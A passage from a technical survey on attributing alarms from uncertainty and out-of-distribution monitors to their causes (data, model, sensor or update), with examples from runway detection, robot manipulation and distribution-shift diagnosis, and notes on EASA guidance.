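|---|---|
| Data part and model part, ImageNet, all twelve methods | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| Data part and model part, CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve | at least 0.93 |
| Estimated unavoidable correlation, ImageNet | at most 0.45 |
| Softmax-based score and Mahalanobis distance, ImageNet | 0.15 |

Some correlation between data uncertainty and model uncertainty is unavoidable because ambiguous images are underrepresented in ImageNet, so networks also know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing the networks' model uncertainty with the disagreement among human annotators. Their estimate is far below the correlations they measured, so most of the correlation comes from the methods.

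The formula itself probably contributes. Neither part can be negative, so both must be small when their total is small. The total is small whenever the average prediction is confident, as a good classifier's is for most images. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, add that classifiers tend to spread their probabilities more evenly on OOD images, which raises the data part on images that should raise only the model part. They note that in the benchmark, the data part detected OOD images about as well as the model part did, and the model part predicted human disagreement about as well as the data part did.

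The low correlation in the last row comes from using two separate scores rather than from the formula. The Mahalanobis distance was almost unrelated to disagreement among annotators, so it complements a score that does reflect ambiguity. In detecting OOD images, it did best on corrupted photographs, but the researchers had tuned it on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next strength. Neither score shows whether the network misread the image.

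The benchmark covers two classification datasets and networks trained to convergence. With little training data, the model part might vary more independently.

### The same image, two different verdicts

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question whether the formula measures the right quantities. They imagine a learner that has seen no data and considers every probability of "cat" from 0 to 1 equally plausible. All its uncertainty should come from ignorance, but the formula gives a data part of 0.72 bits and a model part of only 0.28. The model part reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner that has ruled out every probability except 0 and 1 and finds those two equally plausible. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge.

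Their experiments used deep ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations with ten draws. In one, the networks learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then received shapes that were closer and closer to squares. A near-square is ambiguous, so it should raise the data part, and with the ensemble it roughly did. The Laplace approximation assigned most of the uncertainty to the model part and left the data part almost unchanged. The networks then received irregular polygons, which belong to neither class and should raise the model part. The Laplace approximation raised almost only that part, but the ensemble raised both. An engineer would therefore get a reasonable diagnosis of near-squares only from the ensemble, and of polygons only from the Laplace approximation.

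The data part also depended on how much the networks had learned. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks on growing shares of two image datasets with both methods. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the data part started high and fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the images stayed the same. A high data part can thus result from an undertrained network. When they shrank the images until accuracy fell sharply, the data part rose in every case, as it should, but the model part mostly stayed very low.

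### Which uncertainty counts as the model's

Better estimates would not settle every case, because researchers disagree about what they are estimating. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that has narrowed the options to two models with opposite answers. If model uncertainty means disagreement between the plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models still plausible, it is close to zero. A third definition is based on how densely the training data cover the area around the input, so the uncertainty depends on where the input lies.

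Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz use the density definition. They factor the probability of an image $x$ with label $y$ as

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x),$$

and associate the data part with $p(y \mid x)$ and the model part with $p(x)$. On this definition the "model" part concerns whether the input is typical and has nothing to do with any particular network. Engineers usually estimate it from a network's features, however, and so the network comes back in. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz see some advantage in building the estimate from scratch, because of the information that classifiers discard.

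A detector can also be too simple for its task. One with too few layers, for example, might never learn to tell runways from taxiways, however many examples it sees. Some researchers define the data part as the error that remains for the best model of the chosen type, so they would count this weakness as data uncertainty. Others count it as model uncertainty, because the engineer could choose a larger network. Only the second definition is useful to a team deciding what to repair.

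The boundary can also move the other way. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, fog may hide a runway so that no network could find it in an ordinary camera's image, but an infrared camera might remove the doubt. Whether the uncertainty is irreducible then depends on whether the team can add an infrared camera.

According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Sale and colleagues attribute the split's alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" rather than to the distinction itself. They may be right, and a better framework could fix the odd values for the ignorant learner. But it would not show whether the input or the model is at fault unless it also divided the model part, which covers both unusual inputs and ordinary inputs that the model has learned poorly.

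### The error that agreement hides

Alamri and colleagues derive the entropy formula from a broader one with a third term, called grounding, which measures how far the model's predictions are from reality. An engineer can compute the data and model parts from the predictions alone, but the grounding term generally requires the true distribution of labels. The airplane's missing uncertainty belongs in this term. A monitor in operation can't calculate it for the same reason it can't confirm a misreading.

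Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, make a similar term measurable in the laboratory. If a network predicts a number and squared error is the loss, the expected loss at a given input is

$$\text{noise} + \text{spread of plausible truths} + (\text{best estimate} - \text{prediction})^2.$$

The best estimate is the average over all the functions that the training data leave plausible. Wizgall and colleagues count as epistemic both the spread of those functions and the squared gap between the network's prediction and the best estimate. In an invented example, a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway in units of 100 metres. The noise and the spread are each 1, the best estimate is 20, and the network predicts 26. The expected loss is 1 + 1 + 6² = 38, of which 37 is epistemic. Even a perfect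 measurement of the spread would account for only 1 of those 37.

To obtain true values for comparison, Wizgall and colleagues took real inputs from 13 tabular datasets and generated artificial targets from known families of functions. This let them calculate which functions remained plausible after training and score 17 methods against the exact answer. Most methods tracked the spread more closely than the full epistemic term and so missed the gap. SNGP (the distance-preserving network) and a method based on Gaussian processes came closest. The ranking may not carry over to image classifiers, because these were regression problems on tables, but classification has a counterpart to the missing term. Wizgall and colleagues also warn that even a perfect epistemic estimate might not solve OOD detection.

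### Choosing which images to label

The split is more useful to an engineer who has many unlabelled images and can label only a few. The clear cat and the silhouette both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, so a rule based on the total can't choose between them. A rule based on the model part picks the cat, which is the better image to label. If an annotator labels it "cat", the odds between the two members go from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of the one that gave "cat" a probability of 0.9. Labelling the silhouette would leave the odds at 1:1, because both members gave it the same probabilities.

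Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), a widely used method, selects images by this score. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the score is high only when the average prediction is uncertain but the individual models are fairly confident, which can only happen if they disagree.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, criticize the formula but accept that BALD is useful in practice. They argue that mutual information can be a highly inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and that it is a better guide to how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters. That is close to what someone choosing the next image to label needs to know, although some of what a label reveals may not affect the predictions that matter.

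Mistakes also matter less when choosing images to label than when diagnosing an alarm. An engineer choosing images needs only a rough ranking of many, and a poor choice wastes one label. An engineer investigating a single alarm has no other images over which the errors could average out.

The method still depends on several assumptions. The ensemble members must represent real alternatives, which those in Young's collapsed ensembles did not. BALD was also designed for choosing one image at a time and retraining after each label. Engineers usually take a batch of the highest-scoring images, and these could be successive frames of the same approach, in which case one label would have resolved the uncertainty about nearly all of them.

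The pool must also contain images that can reduce the model's uncertainty. Young distinguishes a need for more data from a need for different data, which a single uncertainty score can't do. If one training example in 10,000 comes from region B, the model part eventually shrinks, but Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of it remains after 7,800 examples. A team whose detector is uncertain in fog would learn more from a few foggy approaches than from thousands more clear ones.

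## Detecting a fault and finding its cause

Engineers who monitor machines distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault isolation, sometimes called identification, which establishes which thing is wrong. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) give three reasons why a self-driving car needs both: faults differ in severity and call for different responses, designers need to know which component to improve, and regulators may have to trace the cause of an accident.

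Jung (2020), in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, notes that anomaly detectors trained only on fault-free data, as most feature monitors are, give little information about the root cause of an anomaly. Jung addresses this for a combustion engine by running several detectors, each sensitive to some faults but not others, and inferring the cause from which ones raise an alarm.

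### Three tests on the runway detector

Suppose a team runs three tests on the runway detector. One checks image properties such as brightness, one measures how far the detector's features lie from the stored ones, and one compares the detector's answer with that of a second, independently trained detector. In an idealised case, three faults give these results, where 1 is an alarm:

| Fault | Image properties | Feature distance | Disagreement |
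|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Runway type missing from both detectors' training data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defect in the monitored detector | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is the signature of a fault. Two faults are isolable if they produce different test results and so can be told apart. Every pair of rows differs, so the three tests together isolate all three faults. The feature distance alone gives 1 in every row, so it detects all three faults but can't distinguish between them.

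The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) points out that isolability depends on the whole list of faults. If the team adds fog to the list, and fog also gives (1, 1, 0), the dirty lens is no longer isolable, even though the lens and the tests have not changed. The team would need another test to tell the two apart, such as a visibility sensor at the airport. Antonante and colleagues assume that designers know the possible failures in advance, and suggest adding an "unknown" entry for the rest.

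### When a test misses a fault

The table assumes that a test always reacts to its faults and never raises a false alarm. Under Jung's definition, fault A is isolable from fault B if some test reacts to A but not to B. The definition doesn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence against a fault. The dirty lens is isolable from the missing runway type because only the lens sets off the image check. The missing runway type isn't isolable from the dirty lens, because the only test that reacts to it, the feature test, also reacts to the lens. If only the feature test raises an alarm, the lens may still be dirty, with a smudge too faint for the image check to detect.

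Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues follow the same logic in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025), treating a test that raises no alarm as "no conclusion". They consider false alarms especially harmful because they eliminate the true cause, while missed alarms leave too many candidates. For example, if the runway type is missing from the training data and the image check raises a false alarm, the result is (1, 1, 0), and the team wrongly concludes that the lens is dirty and cleans it.

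Their own tests compare sensor readings with the predictions of neural networks trained on fault-free data. Like a feature alarm, a large difference is ambiguous, because it could mean that the machine is faulty or that the conditions are unfamiliar to the network. They therefore discard a test result when the networks in an ensemble disagree too much, which helps only to the extent that the networks disagree more in unfamiliar conditions.

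### Detectors that fail together

The disagreement test fails when both detectors make the same mistake. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that report the same wrong label, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Suppose each runway detector misreads 5% of ordinary pictures. If their errors were independent, the second detector would also fail on only 5% of the pictures that the first misreads. If the two learned from similar pictures, it might fail on 40% of them. When both make the same mistake, the defect gives (0, 1, 0), the same signature as a missing runway type.

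An unfamiliar input can also look like a defect in one detector. The table assumes that both detectors respond alike to a runway type that neither has seen. If they guess differently, the result is (0, 1, 1), the same as for a defect in one of them. Deep ensembles rely on such differences, since they treat disagreement between networks as a sign of unfamiliar input. The test separates the two causes only if the detectors fail independently on ordinary pictures and identically on unfamiliar ones, and no training method guarantees that combination.

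### Two faults at once

Even perfect tests can fail to identify which faults are present when several occur together. If each test raises an alarm whenever at least one of the faults it detects is present, a dirty lens and a missing runway type together give (1, 1, 0), the same as a dirty lens alone. A missing type and a defect together give (0, 1, 1), the same as the defect alone. The eight possible combinations of the three faults, including no fault, produce only five patterns.

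Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if its test results always identify the faults correctly when no more than κ are present. This requires any two different sets of up to κ faults to give different results. The runway table meets this condition for κ = 1 but not for κ = 2. An earlier paper, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), took the idea from research on computers whose processors test one another. Isolating any number of simultaneous faults requires what *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) calls strong isolability. In its simplest form, this means each fault has a test that reacts only to that fault. A feature distance that reacts to everything cannot serve as such a test.

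In one of their examples, the diagnosis depends on how many faults are allowed at once. A car combines a list of obstacles from lidar, a laser-based sensor, with a list from a camera. One test compares the camera's list with the lidar's, and another compares it with the combined list. If both tests fail, the camera alone may be faulty, but so may any two of the three components (the camera, the lidar and the step that combines their lists), or all three. The failures identify the camera as the cause only if we assume that a single component is faulty.

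Antonante and colleagues ran 18 such comparisons on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. A probabilistic model of how faults lead to test results was 96.7% accurate at identifying which outputs were wrong and how, but only 83.0% accurate at identifying faults in the components that produced them. A simple rule did slightly better on components, at 85.6%. Whenever two sources disagreed, the rule was to blame the one the designers had ranked as less reliable.

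Finding the faulty component would still not show whether its input was unusual. In the experiments, the only failure the researchers included for the camera and lidar detectors was "out-of-distribution sample", and they marked it as present whenever the detector's output was wrong. An ordinary scene that the detector misread therefore got the same label as an unusual scene that it misread.

### Choosing an action that separates the causes

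Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, start from the problem that two causes can trigger the same test. Their program predicts what the tests would show under each possible fault, given where the robot is and how it is moving. It compares these predictions with the actual results $r$ and updates the probability $w_i$ of each fault $\delta_i$ by Bayes' rule:

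$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,p(r \mid u, \delta_i)}{\sum_j w_j\,p(r \mid u, \delta_j)}.$$

The symbol $u$ stands for the robot's control action, which the program can choose so that the faults lead to different results. Suppose a runway alarm comes from either a smudge on the lens or an unfamiliar marking on the runway, with equal probability. While the aircraft flies straight, the odd patch stays near the centre of the picture in either case. If the aircraft turns slightly, a smudge stays in the same place in the picture, while a marking moves with the runway. If the patch stays put after the turn with probability 0.9 for a smudge and 0.1 for a marking, seeing it stay put raises the probability of a smudge from 50% to 90%.

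To choose the action, Han and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $p_i^u$ is the distribution of test results under fault $i$ and action $u$, and $p_0$ is the fault-free distribution averaged over actions, the value of the action for diagnosing fault $i$ is

$$D(p_i^u \,\|\, p_0) + \sum_{j \neq i} D(p_i^u \,\|\, p_j^u).$$

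The first term rewards detecting a fault, and the sum rewards isolating it. The program weights these values by each fault's current probability, subtracts a penalty for leaving the planned path, and searches for the best action.

A simulated spacecraft used one camera to work out its position relative to an asteroid. The possible faults were a fast-moving scene, a damaged lens and a lack of visible detail. Six tests measured properties such as the number of landmarks found and image sharpness. Fast motion and a lack of detail both reduce the number of landmarks found, so the landmark count can't distinguish between them. Only fast motion strongly affects the tests that measure movement, so those tests can help tell the two faults apart.

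Every method, including a simple set of thresholds, isolated severe faults within 0.4 seconds. When the faults were mild, passive diagnosis gave ambiguous results, and only the method that chose its actions succeeded. Updating the probabilities without choosing actions failed to diagnose mild motion faults, and random movements did worse than chosen ones.

The method assumes that exactly one fault from a known list is present. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) also assumes that two types of fault don't occur in the same run. All three faults in the asteroid experiment concern the camera or the scene. Han and colleagues intend the method to cover neural network errors too, but they did not simulate one, so their results don't show whether an action can distinguish an unusual picture from an ordinary one that the network misread.

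### What an unattributed alarm does to repair

A team that has detected a fault but not isolated it doesn't know what to repair. Each of the usual repairs addresses a different cause:

| Cause | Repair | Cost if the cause was something else |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Clean the lens | A short inspection |
| Runway type missing from the training data | Collect and label pictures of it, then retrain | A data campaign that leaves the fault in place |
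| Defect from training | Change the training method or the network | New errors on pictures the detector used to read correctly |
| Conditions the detector can't handle | Restrict the operational design domain (ODD) | Loss of service in conditions that were safe |
| Faulty update | Return to the previous version | Loss of whatever the update improved |

Some repairs are easy enough to serve as tests. If the team cleans the lens and the alarms stop, the lens was probably the cause. Retraining doesn't work as a test, because the team also has to refit the monitor to the new features. If the new training set includes the recent smudged pictures, the monitor will count them as normal, and the alarms will stop even though the lens is still dirty.

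Detecting errors is enough to reject a prediction, but not to decide what to repair. A well-trained detector behind a dirty lens could make the same errors on the same hundred flights as a badly trained detector behind a clean one. A monitor that caught every error would score perfectly in both cases, but the maintenance crew could not tell from its alarms whether to clean the lens or retrain the detector.

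### When the model changes and the pictures don't

A model update makes a useful test case because the team knows what changed. Suppose an update swaps two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections. Every prediction stays the same, but an ordinary picture that used to give the features (5, 0) now gives (0, 5). A monitor still centred on (5, 0), with the identity matrix as its covariance, computes a distance of √50, or about 7.1. With a threshold of 3, it raises an alarm on ordinary pictures for which the detector's predictions are correct. The alarm occurs because the monitor is out of date, not because the input or the prediction is at fault.

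Real updates cause similar problems. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read hidden features, on language models before and after updates. Fine-tuning caused a large drop in performance for 43–54% of the combinations of probe and layer, and made about one in seven unusable. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, caused no operational failures in 840 cases. After fine-tuning, the features still contained the relevant information, but in a form that the old probes could not detect reliably. Unlike a feature distance, a probe detects particular content, so an update may stop it from raising an alarm instead of triggering one.

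A team can easily keep the old probe and choose a new threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes using stored harmless prompts to do this after an update. A new threshold can restore the intended rate of false alarms, but it may not restore the probe's ability to catch anything. In the swapped-neuron example, the team would have to raise the threshold above 7.1 to accept ordinary pictures. A strange picture that now gives (5, 0) would have a distance of zero and pass. Refitting the monitor to the new features fixes both the false alarms and the missed detections.

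Stored inputs are also useful for diagnosis because they hold one possible cause constant. Suppose a team runs both versions of the detector on stored and new pictures and gets these invented alarm rates:

| | Stored pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector, old monitor | 2% | 3% |
| Updated detector, old monitor | 20% | 21% |

Changing the detector adds 18 percentage points on either set, and changing the pictures adds one. The update therefore caused most of the rise, although the alarms alone don't show whether the new detector is worse or only different. The team can find out by checking the new detector's accuracy on the stored pictures, for which it has the right answers. A team that has never changed its detector has no earlier version to compare it with.

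*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) puts the repairs for a monitored safety classifier in a fixed order. The operator labels a fresh sample, refits the probes, and accepts them if they catch nearly as many harmful items as before without blocking many more harmless ones. If no refitted probe passes, the operator labels more items, up to a fixed budget. Fine-tuning the classifier is the last resort because it changes the features, so the probes must then be refitted again.

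Sometimes the data and the model change together, as when a hospital retrains a model on pictures from new scanners. In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) note that methods for detecting shifts usually produce "an alarm rather than an explanation". They bound the change in a model's expected loss on the original data by a sum of terms. One term depends on how much the outputs of the old and new models differ, others on how far the inputs have moved, and the rest on how much worse each model does on fresh data than on its training data. Which term is large suggests a remedy. For example, a large difference in outputs may mean that the retraining was unstable.

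The swapped neurons would correctly add nothing to the output term. But the sum of the terms is only an upper limit on the actual change, so a large term doesn't prove that its cause did any harm. Anjidani and colleagues also assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

### From single alarms to a fall in accuracy

Attribution becomes more manageable when a team looks at many inputs and has the right answers for some of them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a fall in accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the distribution in operation, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ the model's expected loss on input $x$ under each. The two losses can be compared only on inputs that occur in both distributions,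 so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$ with density proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the inputs. The increase in loss is then

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard but familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new or rare inputs}}.$$

An invented example with three recorded conditions shows how the split works:

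| Condition | Share in $P$ | Share in $Q$ | Share in $S$ | Error under $P$ | Error under $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 40% | 67% | 3% | 3% |
| Dusk | 20% | 40% | 33% | 12% | 18% |
| Snow | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 40% |

The overall error rises from 4.8% to 16.4%. Of the 11.6 percentage points, 1.2 come from a larger share of hard but familiar inputs, 2.0 from a changed relation, and 8.4 from new or rare inputs, mainly snow. The changed relation appears at dusk, where the error rises although the recorded condition is the same. Perhaps airports installed new lights that aren't in the records.

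Cai and colleagues tried the method on census data, where a model predicts whether someone has a job. They constructed each shift themselves, so they knew the right diagnosis:

| Training data | Largest part of the fall | Repair | Accuracy in use, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education, applied to Maryland | Changed relation | Add education to the inputs | 61% → 70% |
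| Only people aged 25 or under | New or rare inputs | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | More hard but familiar inputs | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

The last two cases both involve age, but the repair in the last one required no new data. The experiments don't show how much worse the other repairs would have done in each case.

The method requires labelled examples from both the training distribution and operation. Estimating $S$ requires only the inputs, because a classifier can learn to tell the two groups apart, and the inputs it confuses are the shared ones. Estimating the errors also requires the correct answers. Without labels from operation, nobody could have noticed that the dusk error rose from 12% to 18%, since the recorded inputs looked the same. The runway team would have to mark the true runway in a sample of recent pictures.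 This can take far fewer labels than training a new detector, but the labelling happens after the flight.

The diagnosis also depends on how the team describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classified land use in satellite pictures, and described the pictures by each network's own features. For an ordinary network, most of the fall in accuracy came from a change in the features. The other network, DANN, had learned features that look alike for old and new pictures, and most of its fall came from a change in the relation between features and labels. The change in the world was the same for both networks, so a shift measured in a model's features depends partly on the model.

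Neither part of the split is a defect in the model, because the model's weights never change. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on credit scoring, tests whether a different mix of borrowers or other changes in the inputs explain a model's decline, and attributes the rest to "intrinsic model degradation". This reasoning by elimination is reliable only if the other possible causes have been ruled out, and the rest may instead come from borrowers behaving differently than before or from a relevant fact that nobody recorded.

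Later methods look for more specific causes. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) traces a changed relation to a few input variables and reports that this takes few samples from the new setting. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether either kind of change has harmed any sizeable subgroup, then searches for the variables responsible.

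In one case that Singh and colleagues studied, a model that predicted hospital readmissions was 6.1% less accurate at a second hospital. The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits for both kinds of change. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, changed inputs no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup. The fault was in how the data reached the model, so retraining would have been the wrong repair.

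Another case shows the harm an untargeted repair can do. A model of health insurance coverage, trained on data from Nebraska, did poorly in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73, but in one subgroup the retrained model's AUROC was only 0.42, worse than chance. Updating the model only for the affected people, using only the variables the tests had identified, gave 0.75 overall and 0.66 in that subgroup. The subgroup estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.25–0.59 and 0.47–0.84.

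### Whether acting on an alarm helps

The value of an alarm also depends on the response to it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They saved the state of the simulation at regular points in 1,562 attempts at a task, then restarted from those points with different responses. The robot either continued or carried out a short scripted recovery, in which it paused, let go if necessary and drew back before trying again. In total they ran 128,340 continuations from the saved points. They used the records to calculate the effect of a third response, stopping and starting afresh.

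Whether a robot could still be rescued depended heavily on the response, as well as on the robot's state. In one setting, 14 of 66 failures had a point from which continuing would succeed at least half the time, by a cautious estimate. With scripted recovery, 33 did. But in a setting where the researchers had weakened the controller with random noise, recovery lowered the number from 51 of 87 failures to 41.

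Stopping and starting afresh turned out to tolerate very few false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assume that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth as much as a reset. In the setting with 66 failures, a perfect detector that stopped a failing attempt at once would save 220 steps, worth about 0.23 resets. A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start again on a task it would have finished. There were about 0.16 failures for every success, so the detector breaks even at a false alarm rate of roughly

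$$\frac{0.16 \times 0.23}{1.24} \approx 3\%.$$

Across the two main settings, the limit for a perfect detector ranged from 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, which reacted when the arm had stopped making progress, caught 88% of failures in this setting, but late. The delay lowered its limit to 1.0%, and its actual rate was 7.3%. Acting on its alarms took 0.08 more resets per completed task than ignoring them.

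The usual measures of detection and timing did not reveal this. Five such measures were applied to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and the monitors passed in 61 of the 75 verdicts. Yet acting on the alarms was not clearly cheaper than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. Some monitors did save money on weakened controllers that failed more often. Responding to the same alarms with scripted recovery instead of a reset also cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but it didn't make any monitor clearly worthwhile in the two main settings.

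All 262 failures in the study were attempts that ran out of time. In a task where a failure breaks something, stopping an attempt early would be more useful, and a higher rate of false alarms would be acceptable. The study can also compare responses without diagnosing the fault, because a simulator can replay the same moment with each response and show which one works best. A pilot landing an aircraft can't replay the moment, and resetting a robot doesn't stop it from dropping the next block in the same way.

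## Monitors that read the input without the model

An engineer can check a picture before it reaches the detector, so that an error by the detector can't set off the alarm. Dario and colleagues built a runway monitoring system with two such checks and a third after the detector.

### Three checks in a row

The first check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the operational design domain (ODD), assuming that instruments such as GPS supply these values in flight. The ODD limits distance and lateral angle, and it requires a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, roll and yaw within 10 degrees, and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. An alarm from this check is easy to interpret because the engineer can see which value was out of range. The ODD also excludes fog and rain, but the check does not cover weather because the dataset does not record it.

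The second check monitors the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of the input without using the model. Dario and colleagues fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities with a lower and an upper limit) to the training values of each property and cut off the extreme tails, for example the outermost 1%.

The detector then processes the pictures that pass, and the box monitor checks the logits of each detection. The first two checks run before the detector because they don't need its results. In the classification by Dario and colleagues, only the second check is an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, and most published "OOD detectors" would belong in the third position, as out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors.

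In this arrangement, an alarm from the first check would suggest a problem with the flight conditions, one from the second a problem with the picture, and one from the third a problem with the detector. The last inference works by elimination, so it depends on the first two checks having caught any problem with the conditions or the picture.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

EASA's 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team. Under objective EXP-05, developers should monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution", which covers the first two runway checks. EXP-06 and EXP-07 concern the output, which should stay within the specified limits of performance and confidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based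 Landing System* finds the third target, the network's internal representation of the situation, in the objectives on human factors.

None of the three output and input objectives requires the system to identify in flight what caused an alarm. But under the guidance on recording, developers should record the monitors' results and enough information to determine the nature of each deviation and reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. If the record includes the pictures, an engineer can later mark the true runway in them and find out which alarms accompanied an error.

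The 2024 text, Issue 02, is the latest final version. EASA (2026) has since proposed Issue 03, which adds other AI techniques and more autonomous systems, and took comments on it until 12 August. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September. Neither issue is binding. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, and it planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

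### Errors caught and pictures lost

Dario and colleagues judge all their monitors by three measures, which they adapt from earlier work by Guérin and others. If a test set has $n$ pictures, the measures are

$$\text{SG} = \frac{\#\{\text{wrong, rejected}\}}{n}, \quad \text{RH} = \frac{\#\{\text{wrong, accepted}\}}{n}, \quad \text{AC} = \frac{\#\{\text{right, rejected}\}}{n}.$$

Safety gain (SG) is the share of all pictures on which the monitor stops an error. Residual hazard (RH) is the share on which an error gets through, and availability cost (AC) is the share on which the monitor rejects a correct prediction. SG and RH add up to the detector's error rate.

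The first experiment used the 2,212 test pictures without alteration. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all pictures, and the last follows from them:

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Errors among rejected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Flight conditions (ODD) | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image properties (OOD) | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Box monitor (OMS) | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
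| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the monitors stopped about 215 of the detector's 447 errors and needlessly rejected about 690 pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct predictions to be used in a safety-critical system.

The detector was wrong on 20% of all pictures, so a monitor that rejected pictures at random would score about 20% in the last column. The two checks that don't use the detector hardly did better. With all three monitors, the system rejected two pictures in five, but the error rate among accepted pictures fell only to 17.7%.

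The separate safety gains add up to 12.7 points, but the combined gain is 9.7, so the monitors caught some of the same errors. Three unrelated monitors with the same individual gains would have a combined gain of about 10.2 points. The measured gain is slightly lower, which means the monitors overlap slightly more than unrelated ones would. This gives no sign that each monitor specializes in errors the others miss. Dario and colleagues, however, regard the combined gain as close to the sum and take this as evidence that the monitors are complementary.

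The image check also rejected 19% of these pictures. If it cut off 1% at each end of each of the four properties, it would reject at most 8% of pictures like those in training. Either the new runways look different or the fitted curves describe the training pictures poorly. The image check may therefore raise an alarm because its summary of normal pictures is too narrow, and a feature monitor's summary may have the same problem.

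### The same pictures with fog, blur and noise

For the second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered every test picture in five ways (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise), each at three strengths. The flight data stayed the same, so the first check could not react. Four of the fifteen resulting sets show how differently the other two monitors behaved. All figures are percentages of pictures:

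| Alteration | Detector's errors | Image check: SG | Image check: AC | Box monitor: SG | Box monitor: AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, strongest | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Brightness, strongest | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

Under the strongest noise, the image check caught every error by rejecting every picture. Under the mildest noise, it still rejected 99.8% of pictures, although the detector was right on 68%. The check detects noise extremely well but doesn't identify which noisy pictures the detector will misread.

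The result for fog is similar, but the rejections may not have been mistakes. The detector found the runway in 71% of the foggiest pictures, so the check's availability cost was very high. However, the ODD requires clear weather, so a team that follows the specification would want the system to reject those pictures even when the detector can find the runway.

Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the image check rejected only 19.4% of the blurred pictures, almost the same share as of the originals. Four simple properties evidently don't capture everything that makes a picture hard to read.

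The box monitor did worst under the strongest noise, as did the detector. The detector was wrong on only 36% of the pictures the monitor rejected, compared with 82% of all pictures, so an alarm indicated that an error was less likely. A plausible reason is that the monitor can check only the detections it receives. If noise makes the detector miss the runway entirely, there may be no logits to compare with the boxes.

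### What the results imply about causes

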